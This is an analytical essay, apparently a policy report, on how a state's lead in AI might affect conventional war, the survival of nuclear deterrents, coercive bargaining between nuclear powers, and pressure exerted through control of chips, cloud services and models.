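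Attackers currently seem to have the advantage in cyberspace. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasons given by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacking AI can tell whether it has succeeded, because its malicious program either runs or doesn't. A defending AI often can't tell, and its mistakes may shut down the system it is protecting. People therefore need to approve many of the defending AI's actions, which slows the defence.

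AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. The head of the same agency said in November that AI was letting people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Later that month, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) described an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. The leader in AI could repair its own systems first and leave its rivals' flaws unrepaired. But countries use much of the same commercial software, so a published repair would protect rivals as well.

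### What a lead could do to states without nuclear weapons

Against a state without nuclear weapons, a lead of a few months would mostly help a country that was already much stronger. It could use better hacking and targeting to shut down air defenses, find commanders and win the opening days of a war with fewer losses. This might be enough to overthrow a weak government or seize a small territory before anyone could help, but probably not to defeat a large, determined country. Iran had no nuclear weapons and was far behind the United States in AI, yet it was still fighting after months of bombing. Many other states without nuclear weapons have nuclear-armed allies.

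A lead of several years could be very different if the leader used the time to build what its AI had designed. The leader might have large fleets of autonomous weapons and factories that could replace them quickly. It could then probably destroy the conventional forces of almost any state without nuclear weapons, much as the American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in 1991. Fearon's argument about defense assumes that the defender has comparable AI, so it would hardly apply to such a state.

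Governing a defeated country would be harder than defeating its army. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad in about three weeks, but American forces then fought insurgents for years. Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, occupying a country with Iran's population of about 90 million would take 1.8 million soldiers or police, more than the active-duty American military.

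Robots could replace the soldiers needed for an occupation. If each robot replaced one soldier and cost $100,000, roughly the price of an industrial robot, 1.8 million of them would cost $180 billion, about a fifth of what the United States spent on defense in 2024. Nobody has yet built a robot that can police a hostile city, and the first ones would probably cost more. But a state or project several years ahead in AI might be able to build them in large numbers. It also would not have to occupy every country. After it had defeated two or three, other governments might give in without a fight, or they might hurry to get nuclear weapons.

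## Whether AI could remove a rival's nuclear deterrent

A state with nuclear weapons could lose every conventional battle against an AI leader and still destroy the leader's cities. To dominate it completely, the leader would first have to remove its secure second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after being attacked. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote about this problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In a later interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to do it: destroying all the weapons at once, cutting off the order to fire them, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

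### How states protect their weapons

Submarines are the safest place to keep nuclear missiles. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which move often and can be concealed in tunnels or under netting. Missiles in silos can't be hidden, so the silos are hardened, or built so strongly that only a nearly direct hit will destroy them. Bombers can disperse to many airfields or stay in the air.

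To retaliate, a state also needs someone who can give the order. Governments bury some command posts as deep as 700 meters, put others in aircraft, and send orders by several separate routes. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the captain to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to lower commanders if the leadership was dead. Russia has reportedly kept it, according to West Point's Modern War Institute.

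Few countries use all these methods. The United States has no truck-mounted missiles, because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons on their highways. Britain has only submarines, so a breakthrough in finding them would threaten its deterrent much more than Russia's.

### Finding and destroying every weapon

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued before the current wave of AI that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Their paper *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) gives two reasons why it has become more effective: more accurate missiles have made hardened sites less secure, and better remote sensing has made weapons harder to hide. A missile that lands half as far from a silo needs only about an eighth of the explosive power to destroy it, and smaller explosions can cause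 much less fallout.

AI could strengthen both trends. It could use satellite images to narrow down where each missile truck might be, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover the area. At sea, it could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar to find submarines. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the result a "transparent ocean". Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes tiny drones that would sabotage nuclear forces from inside the enemy's territory.

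Submarines also stay in service for decades, and sensors could improve much faster than submarines are replaced. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. In that scenario, by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had begun its first patrol, sensing would be about 50 years ahead of the level now expected when that submarine retires.

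Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming a great power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, mostly by doing the work of engineers, lawyers and managers. The leader in AI could then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and missiles to disarm a rival.

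Pimpale's own evidence suggests a saving of less than tenfold. At the two rocket companies he examines, research, development and administration account for roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper, since some cost over $100,000 even though their physical components may be worth only a few thousand. But a rival a few months behind in AI would soon have cheaper engineering too.

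Several replies concern the search itself. In the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were in danger. Other countries' submarines may be less safe. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy says that even then, it never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal at once.

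In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) adds that an attacker who finds a missile truck still has to pass its position to a weapon, and the truck may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. Watching the oceans for submarines would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI.

To find hidden weapons, an attacker must combine readings from many sensors and work out which come from the same object. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match their readings. Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), as summarized by Fearon, argues that for a disarming strike this problem may be too hard for any computer, because the data are incomplete and the possibilities multiply so quickly.

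Winter-Levy isn't sure he would make so strong a claim, and his doubt is reasonable. A good program doesn't have to try every combination, and mathematical results about the hardest cases may not apply to typical ones. The argument about missing information is stronger, because no program can recover what the sensors never picked up.

The rival would also try to mislead the attacker. It could put netting over roads, build dummy launchers, play recordings of submarine sounds underwater or send out drones that imitate submarines. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI. A rival that did have good AI could use it to plan more convincing deceptions or insert false images into the attacker's satellite data. Fearon notes that if missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move them into large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal,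 where enemy navies couldn't reach them.

### How reliable an attack would have to be

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers, and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all is about 90 percent. The table gives the chance of destroying every launcher in arsenals of different sizes.

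| Probability of destroying each launcher | 20 launchers | 100 launchers | 500 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82 percent | 37 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 0.999 | 98 percent | 90 percent | 61 percent |
| 0.9999 | 99.8 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent |

A country can thus make itself much harder to disarm just by building more launchers. According to Arms Control Today, China has added 350 land-based launchers to about 140 older ones, which puts it close to the last column even without counting its submarines.

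These figures are based on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In a real attack, one software error might save many launchers at once. In the extreme case, the attack destroys all 100 launchers 99 percent of the time and none the rest of the time. Each launcher still has a 0.99 probability of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all of them rises from 37 percent to 99 percent. Any failure, however, would leave all 100 launchers available for retaliation. Correlation can also hurt the attacker. If the attacker has enough weapons for only 99 of the 100 launchers, picks its targets at random and never misses, each launcher again has a 0.99 probability of being destroyed, but one always survives.

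The attacker also can't be certain of the probability itself. If it is 90 percent confident that the figure is 0.999 but sees a 10 percent chance that decoys have cut it to 0.9, its chance of complete success drops from 90 to 81 percent. If the decoys do work, about ten launchers will survive.

Testing would not remove this doubt. By a common statistical rule, an attacker would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would fail. It might do that for a single component, but Fearon points out that it could never rehearse the whole operation, with its thousands of steps, against the real enemy. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon. A president might be more willing if the same AI had been right about almost everything else for years, though the consequences of a mistake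 would be just as severe.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker that couldn't destroy every weapon might try to stop anyone from using them. American nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and communication links. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network. Months after his interview came out, OpenAI's models broke into Britain's hardest simulated company network, so the threat now looks more serious. Even a short disruption might give the attacker time to destroy submarines and launchers before they could fire.

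Nuclear command networks are probably much harder to break into than a company's network. Governments already keep many of them off the internet, and Fearon expects governments to isolate them more strictly as AI improves. Governments could also protect messages with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. An attacker would probably need access to the network long before the attack, and being discovered could start a war. The attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network, so it would have to practice on a model of a system it knew only partly. Even if the attack worked, the defenders might repair the damage, and a British submarine captain cut off from the government could open the prime minister's letter of instructions.

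The one large gap in Fearon's defense is that isolating a network from the internet does not help if AI can manipulate or blackmail the people who run it or the country's leaders. He admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about that, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

### Shooting down the missiles

With a good enough missile defense, the attacker wouldn't need a perfect strike. In the example with 100 launchers, suppose each carries one missile and the strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. A defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each surviving missile would raise the chance of escaping retaliation from 37 to 90 percent. Missile defense would help far less against a submarine that got away. If the submarine fired 200 warheads, even a defense with a 99 percent chance of stopping each one would have only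 about a 13 percent chance of stopping them all.

Aschenbrenner expects thousands of mass-produced interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites the Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted about 99 percent of roughly 300 weapons. But more than half of those weapons were slow drones. A long-range nuclear missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, leaves the defender less than 30 minutes to respond, and can release decoys that are much cheaper than interceptors.

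Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this cost disadvantage. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts only a tenfold one. With a tenfold reduction, the interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and decoys would still favor the attacker.

AI could help tell decoys from warheads, but it would need data on what the decoys look like. Rivals could corrupt that data by staging misleading missile tests. They could also use missiles that change course unpredictably. If these measures failed, they could avoid missiles altogether, for example by sending underwater drones toward ports or hiding weapons inside the leading state's territory in advance. Fearon doesn't see how any AI short of near-universal mind control could guarantee protection against all of these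 methods.

The United States is trying to build a much larger missile defense. President Donald Trump ordered the program, later named Golden Dome, in January 2025, and that May he put its cost at $175 billion. It includes interceptors in orbit, an idea the United States abandoned after the Cold War partly because of the expense. Winter-Levy mentioned a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. The estimates probably differ so much because they assume very different systems.

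Russia has been preparing for better American defenses since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. One of its responses is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, which President Putin said Russia had tested in October 2025. In May 2025, China and Russia jointly condemned Golden Dome, the American missile defense plan, as destabilizing. Golden Dome can't have caused China's silo buildup, which began earlier, but older worries about American missile defense may have contributed. American officials said China also tested a weapon in 2021 that went partly around the world before gliding to its target, a route that can avoid defenses facing the usual direction of attack.

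### Methods nobody has thought of

These replies all concern known methods, and human strategists can hardly rule out a method that none of them has imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could also produce "unknown unknowns", and Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence might find a way to deactivate every nuclear weapon remotely.

Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI could do anything that physics allows, the threats would be endless and nothing could defend against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all such AI research everywhere immediately. Racing for these powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence would struggle to do, such as predict the outcome of a complicated,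 unique event from incomplete information.

Fearon is right that governments can't plan around unlimited powers, but this doesn't make a surprise unlikely. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". The next day, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The first bomb still took 12 years and an enormous industrial effort. A superintelligence might need much less time, but the leader would still have to build the new weapon and use it without a rehearsal, risking its own cities if it failed.

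Much depends on whether the leader in AI could turn its advantage into a working weapon before its rivals adapted. If it had to fill the oceans with sensors or put thousands of interceptors in orbit, rivals would see this and have years to respond. If it used AI to better analyze intelligence it already collected, the change could be almost impossible for rivals to see. Winter-Levy thinks a rival could then be vulnerable for a time without knowing it. He expects politics and bureaucracy to slow the leader down even then, but he and Lalwani both say very fast AI progress could change their conclusions.

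### The danger of partial success

AI might weaken a deterrent without removing it. China has a little over 600 warheads, so an attack that destroyed 90 percent of them would leave about 60. Most academic specialists think that is far more than any government would risk facing, and that trying to reduce the number further is pointless and dangerous. American policy has long been based on a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy says that how much destruction a leader would accept is a political question that technology can't settle. The answer also affects how the two sides bargain.

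A government that feared for its deterrent would probably build more weapons and decoys. It might also adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. That would make its missiles harder to destroy but leave little time to catch a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Horowitz worries that a future officer might trust an AI system too much to make the same judgment.

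Governments might also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, or automate retaliation. In 2022 North Korea declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Horowitz expects countries to take fewer such risks the more confident they are that they can retaliate. He also thinks AI could make warning systems safer by detecting launches sooner, giving leaders more time to think.

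The Modern War Institute article suggests that if AI filled the world with decoys and false signals, governments might build more weapons out of fear. But they might also hesitate to attack because they couldn't be sure what they would hit.

Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis or the early days of a war, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike and see some advantage in going first. Lieber and Press warned in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that stopping a conventional war from turning nuclear would be much harder than most analysts believed. An AI leader could make such escalation more likely just by convincing a rival that its weapons were no longer safe, even if the leader did not intend to attack them.

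## What superiority buys against a state that can still retaliate

An AI leader that couldn't be sure of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons might still hope to frighten the rival into giving way. How much it could get would depend on what it demanded and how much each side cared.

### Why compellence is hard

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear strategy, distinguished between taking something by force and getting it by threatening to hurt someone. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which states usually had to do before nuclear weapons existed.

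Schelling also thought that compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A state can deter an invasion by announcing what it will do and then waiting, but to make another state withdraw or disarm, it has to set a deadline and keep up the pressure until the other side acts. The target has to back down in public, and it may fear that giving in will bring further demands. An AI leader that wanted to dominate its rivals would have to compel them repeatedly, while they would mostly need to deter it.

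### A wrestling match or an auction

Fearon compares an intense conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the dispute. He compares a crisis between two nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or even by using a few nuclear weapons. A state that has lost every battle can keep bidding, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

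A simple model shows why. A government should prefer standing firm to giving in as long as

*p* < *c* / *W*

Here *p* is the chance that standing firm leads to nuclear war, *c* is how much the government would lose by giving in, and *W* is how much it would lose in a nuclear war. Suppose *W* is 100 for both sides. A rival that values its independence at 50 would accept up to a 50 percent risk of war to keep it. A leader that values control over the rival at 5 would accept only a 5 percent risk, so it should back down first. If they were arguing over an island worth 2 to the rival and 5 to the leader, the rival should back down first.

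Missile defenses or a partly successful first strike could reduce the leader's losses. If they cut those losses in half, the leader would accept a 10 percent risk. To accept more risk than the rival would accept to keep its independence, the leader would have to cut its losses by more than 90 percent. Destroying 90 percent of the rival's weapons probably wouldn't be enough, because the rival could aim the rest at the leader's largest cities.

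### Whether more nuclear weapons win crises

Kroenig (2013) argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that nuclear superiority helps in such an auction because the superior side expects to lose less in a war and can therefore accept more risk. He tested this on 20 crises between nuclear states, which gave him 52 observations, one for each participant paired with each opponent in a crisis. States with more warheads than their opponents achieved their basic goals far more often, even after he controlled for conventional strength.

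*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's (2017) book on nuclear coercion, examines 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 in which a state demanded a change and explicitly threatened force. Nuclear states succeeded less often than other states, although the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other factors. Nuclear states did no better against targets without nuclear weapons, and larger arsenals didn't help either.

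| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear states | 210 threats by nuclear and nonnuclear states |
| Definition of success | A state achieves its basic goals | The target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force |
| Success rates | 53 percent with more warheads, 15 percent with fewer | 20 percent with nuclear weapons, 32 percent without |

The studies disagree partly because they count different events. In 1964 the United States flew Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig's data list this as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though neither had demanded anything of the other. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85 percent of the crises in the larger database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. Kroenig replies in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority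 for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that it can be hard to tell compellence, which aims to change the status quo, from deterrence, which aims to preserve it. When the United States told the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba, it was trying to change the status quo if the missiles were already part of it, but to restore the status quo if that means the situation before they arrived.

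They also define success differently. Many studies of crises count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. The Berlin crisis of 1961 is even harder to classify. The Soviet Union demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin. They never left, but the Soviet Union built the Berlin Wall without a war. Kroenig counts the crisis as a Soviet victory, while other scholars count it as a failed Soviet demand.

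Each side has found serious weaknesses in the other's work. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) object that Kroenig counts the same event once as a win and once as a loss. They also say his result disappears if Britain and France get credit for the American weapons that protected them. Kroenig answers that allies sometimes want opposite things, as they did over Suez in 1956, and that his result holds when he leaves out states with a nuclear protector. But Higgins and colleagues reanalyzed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result depended heavily on how they coded the cases and which statistical model they used.

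Kroenig (2013) complains in an earlier post that some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's results make military weakness look like an advantage. One possible explanation is that a stronger state keeps raising its demands until they are no more likely to succeed than anyone else's. If one state demands a village and another demands a province, and each gets its way a third of the time, their success rates are the same but the second state gains far more. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership, but this doesn't measure how much they asked for.

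Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, think the findings conflict because nuclear crises work in different ways. Kroenig's result rests on too few cases to support a prediction about AI. Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is more relevant to domination, since a dominant state would have to make demands. It strongly suggests that a frightening weapon doesn't automatically make threats work. But the leader in AI might have advantages that are easier to use than nuclear weapons, which do little to help a state seize territory or free hostages.

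### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some American officials hoped the monopoly would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. But in those years the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, but it saved the city by flying in food and coal. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade after almost a year.

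Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 under American and United Nations pressure. President Harry Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of it.

The American nuclear monopoly was not overwhelming. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack. The American government also hardly tried to exploit its advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear states include no American threat from those years, successful or failed. The period is good evidence that a monopoly on a powerful weapon doesn't by itself make other states obey, but weaker evidence about what a more ruthless government could have achieved. A state or project that led in AI might also get more from a monopoly if it could produce its new weapons in large numbers.

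### Cuba in 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy blockaded the island and prepared to attack it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

One explanation for why Khrushchev backed down is American nuclear superiority. A Pentagon adviser estimated that the United States would still have at least 483 nuclear weapons after an all-out Soviet attack. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) argues that the United States had military reasons to use nuclear weapons first. If so, it could have accepted more risk than the Soviet Union. But Kennedy didn't seem emboldened. When the head of the Air Force urged him to be more aggressive,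 he replied, "you're talking about the destruction of a country".

*Threading the Needle* (Bowen, 2025) argues that the threat of a conventional invasion mattered more than the nuclear balance. According to one Soviet commander, American forces near Cuba outnumbered the Soviet forces there ten to one. On October 26, when Soviet intelligence reported that an invasion was imminent, Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade. When no invasion came, he also asked Kennedy to remove the American missiles from Turkey. After another warning of an attack, he hurried to accept Kennedy's terms. His demands changed with the danger of invasion, even though the nuclear balance stayed the same.

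The timing favors Bowen's explanation, but the United States had both advantages, so the case can't fully separate their effects. The demand was also limited. Khrushchev could give up the missiles without endangering his own country, and he could tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba. Even then, luck played a part, since a Soviet submarine crew nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

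### North Korea

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's, and its economy is tiny by comparison. Fearon argues that without a powerful ally, such a state would once have been almost helpless against a determined great power. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads but has been unable to make North Korea give up its own. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

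Nuclear weapons are only part of the reason stronger states have not conquered North Korea. In 1968, almost four decades before its first nuclear test, it seized an American spy ship, the USS *Pueblo*, and American threats failed to free the ship. North Korea also has a treaty with China and can bombard Seoul with ordinary artillery. But its weapons have not stopped stronger states from using sanctions to keep it poor and isolated. A nuclear state that fell behind in AI might likewise be safe from conquest but shut out of much of the world economy.

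### What an AI leader could demand

A nuclear rival would probably resist any demand that threatened its survival, such as a demand to give up its weapons or its government. Fearon expects such states to respond by raising the risk of nuclear war or, as a last resort, by using a few weapons. The response to a demand to shut down an AI program is harder to predict. Complying would leave the rival's government in power for now, but the government might expect to be helpless within a few years, and so could care about its AI program almost as much as its independence.

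The leader would have a better chance with demands over a disputed island, a distant base or a weak ally of the rival. Bowen identified 13 demands that one nuclear state made of another under threat of a limited conventional defeat. Only five worked, although two of the other eight were made during the war in Ukraine, which was still going on when he wrote. He argues that such demands succeed only if the challenger can win a limited battle without provoking nuclear war and can itself retaliate if the target escalates.

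Two crises between India and Pakistan illustrate the difference. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir. India drove them from key positions without crossing the line, and Pakistan withdrew the rest. In 2001, after an attack on its parliament, India mobilized more than 500,000 troops and demanded, among other things, that Pakistan hand over 20 suspects. Pakistan handed over none of them. India had no quick, limited way to win, because capturing even small areas of Pakistan would have taken at least four to six weeks of fighting.

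AI might give the leader more options like the one India had in 1999. Better targeting could let the leader disable a few ships or air defenses in hours, before the conflict spread. But a rival might use the same radars and communications for its conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on those systems could look like the start of a disarming strike. Even a small attack would be more dangerous if the rival spread out its nuclear weapons early in a crisis and let local commanders use them, as Pakistan has planned to do.

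### Taking a little at a time

A leader could divide a large demand into many small ones, a method known as salami tactics. In the earlier example, the rival would accept a 50 percent risk of nuclear war to avoid losing 50. If the leader took ten slices worth 5 each, the rival would accept only a 5 percent risk to keep any one of them. A related idea in political science is the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides may feel freer to fight small conventional wars if both are sure that neither will start a nuclear one.

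A rival that recognized the pattern would value the first slice much more, because losing it could mean losing the rest. It could also station troops where the leader couldn't advance without killing them, which would make a strong response more likely. Bowen notes that many theorists doubt anyone can reliably keep such fighting limited. Salami tactics would therefore work best where each step was easy to explain away and the rival was divided over where to draw the line.

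The leader could also apply pressure far short of justifying a nuclear response, such as spreading propaganda, stealing money, disrupting power supplies or restricting access to its technology. A threat to answer a week of blackouts with nuclear weapons would be hard to believe. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that sabotage and cyberattacks may also be hard to trace, which makes them harder to deter by threatening retaliation.

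Secret sabotage is much less useful for compelling a rival, because the target has to know who is hurting it and what would make them stop. Once the leader admitted responsibility, the rival could respond in kind if it had good enough hackers or could damage something the leader valued. Sabotage could still weaken a rival over many years without the leader making a demand. But if it began to threaten the government's survival, the rival might again be willing to risk nuclear war.

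### Whether AI could change the bargaining

AI could affect how much risk each side accepts. A leading state that fought with robots would lose fewer soldiers and might start limited conflicts more often, though robots alone wouldn't protect its cities. AI-generated propaganda might turn a rival's public against resistance. That would matter less in a dictatorship whose ruler expected to lose power or his life by giving in.

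Better information could be more useful. If AI could estimate how much a rival would concede, the leading state could demand that much and no more. But the rival's leaders may not know before a crisis how much they would concede. In April 1961, Khrushchev was sure that no Western statesman would start a nuclear war over West Berlin. By August, after a speech by Kennedy, he told his allies, "Anything is possible in the United States." An AI that had predicted his behavior from his beliefs in April could have been badly wrong by August.

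The leader would also have to convince its rival that it was superior. Even after American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, some senior officials doubted that the American monopoly had ended. According to the Modern War Institute article, superintelligence would probably leave no comparable sign. Demonstrating a new cyberweapon might show the rival how to defend against it, but if the leader kept the weapon secret, the rival might not believe its threats. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, is more hopeful that AGI could eventually reduce misunderstandings between states by improving prediction, but she sees more danger in the uncertain period before it arrives.

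AI might make a state's threats more credible by removing its chance to reconsider. Some American analysts want an AI system that would guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders, partly to make its threats more credible. A weaker state could build one too, and might benefit more, since its greatest need is to convince a stronger opponent that it would retaliate. But two governments could each commit themselves to standing firm and then have no way to stop a war that neither wanted.

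Making believable promises may be the harder problem for an AI leader. A rival might accept a limited demand if it could be sure that no others would follow. In principle, the two sides could build an AI system to monitor an agreement and penalize whoever broke it. But the rival would have to trust a system it might not understand and that the leader might be able to alter or switch off. Unless the two sides solved this problem, the rival might refuse even generous terms, because it would expect the leader to demand more once the leader's advantage had grown.

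## Control of chips, cloud services and models as a means of pressure

A leader in AI could also put pressure on other states by refusing to sell them chips, computing power or models. This is much less dangerous than attacking a nuclear state, and the leader could do it repeatedly. Its gains would depend on how much other states relied on its products and how quickly they could find substitutes.

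### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out the best-known theory of this kind of pressure in *Weaponised interdependence*. They observe that finance, trade and communications tend to run through a few hubs, because a new user gains most by joining the network everyone else already uses. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and few banks could do without it.

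A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the communications that world trade relied on and made detailed plans to use them against its enemies' economies.

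Under the theory, a state must meet two conditions. It must have physical or legal control of the hub, which requires other governments to cooperate if the hubs lie in several countries. It also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. In finance, the United States met both conditions with the help of its European allies, since SWIFT is based in Belgium. On the internet, it could only monitor others, because American law let the government demand data from technology companies but not make them cut other countries off. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, comes from too many sellers for one state to close the market.

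Cutting a country off doesn't always make its government give in. Iran lost access to SWIFT in 2012 and accepted limits on its nuclear program three years later in return for relief from sanctions. But several large Russian banks lost access in 2022, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, so other governments may have concluded that giving in brings no lasting relief.

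### Who controls each layer of AI

Almost every stage of AI production depends on a few hubs. These hubs differ in who controls them and in how soon a cutoff would cause harm.

| Layer | Who could order a cutoff | When users would feel it | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print chips | The Netherlands, and the United States through American parts | Over months or years | Older machines, perhaps later a Chinese one |
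| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan, and the United States through American equipment | Within months, as stocks ran out | Samsung, Intel, and less advanced Chinese factories |
| Chip design | The United States | Over months or years, since old chips keep working | Huawei and other Chinese designers |
| Cloud services | Mostly the United States, and the country that hosts the data center | Within hours | Chinese or local data centers |
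| Closed models | The United States | Within hours | Open-weight models |

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. A chip factory that lost access to ASML could keep using the machines it had, but it couldn't easily expand, and its output would fall as parts wore out. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced type of machine. The Chinese government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

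TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, by common estimates. The United States claims authority over many of them because American tools and software help to make them. In 2020 it used this claim to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, a Chinese company. Huawei's phone sales collapsed once its stockpile of chips ran low, but in 2023 it released a phone with a fairly advanced chip from a Chinese factory. Three years is a long time compared with an AI lead of several months, and the chip was still well behind TSMC's best. But China could blockade Taiwan or destroy the factories, so the United States can't count on keeping this means of pressure.

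Cloud services are much quicker to switch off. In July 2025, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by a Russian oil company, Microsoft suddenly cut off the refiner's email and other services. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Segal suggests that companies could also use this power for their own purposes, cutting a weak state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

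A state or project with only a short lead in AI would want a cutoff that worked fast, but the fastest cutoffs are also the easiest to escape. A user who loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one in days if chips are available, whereas replacing the chips could take many years. Losing access to a closed model would be harder to escape if the best closed models pulled far ahead, because open-weight models would then be poor substitutes.

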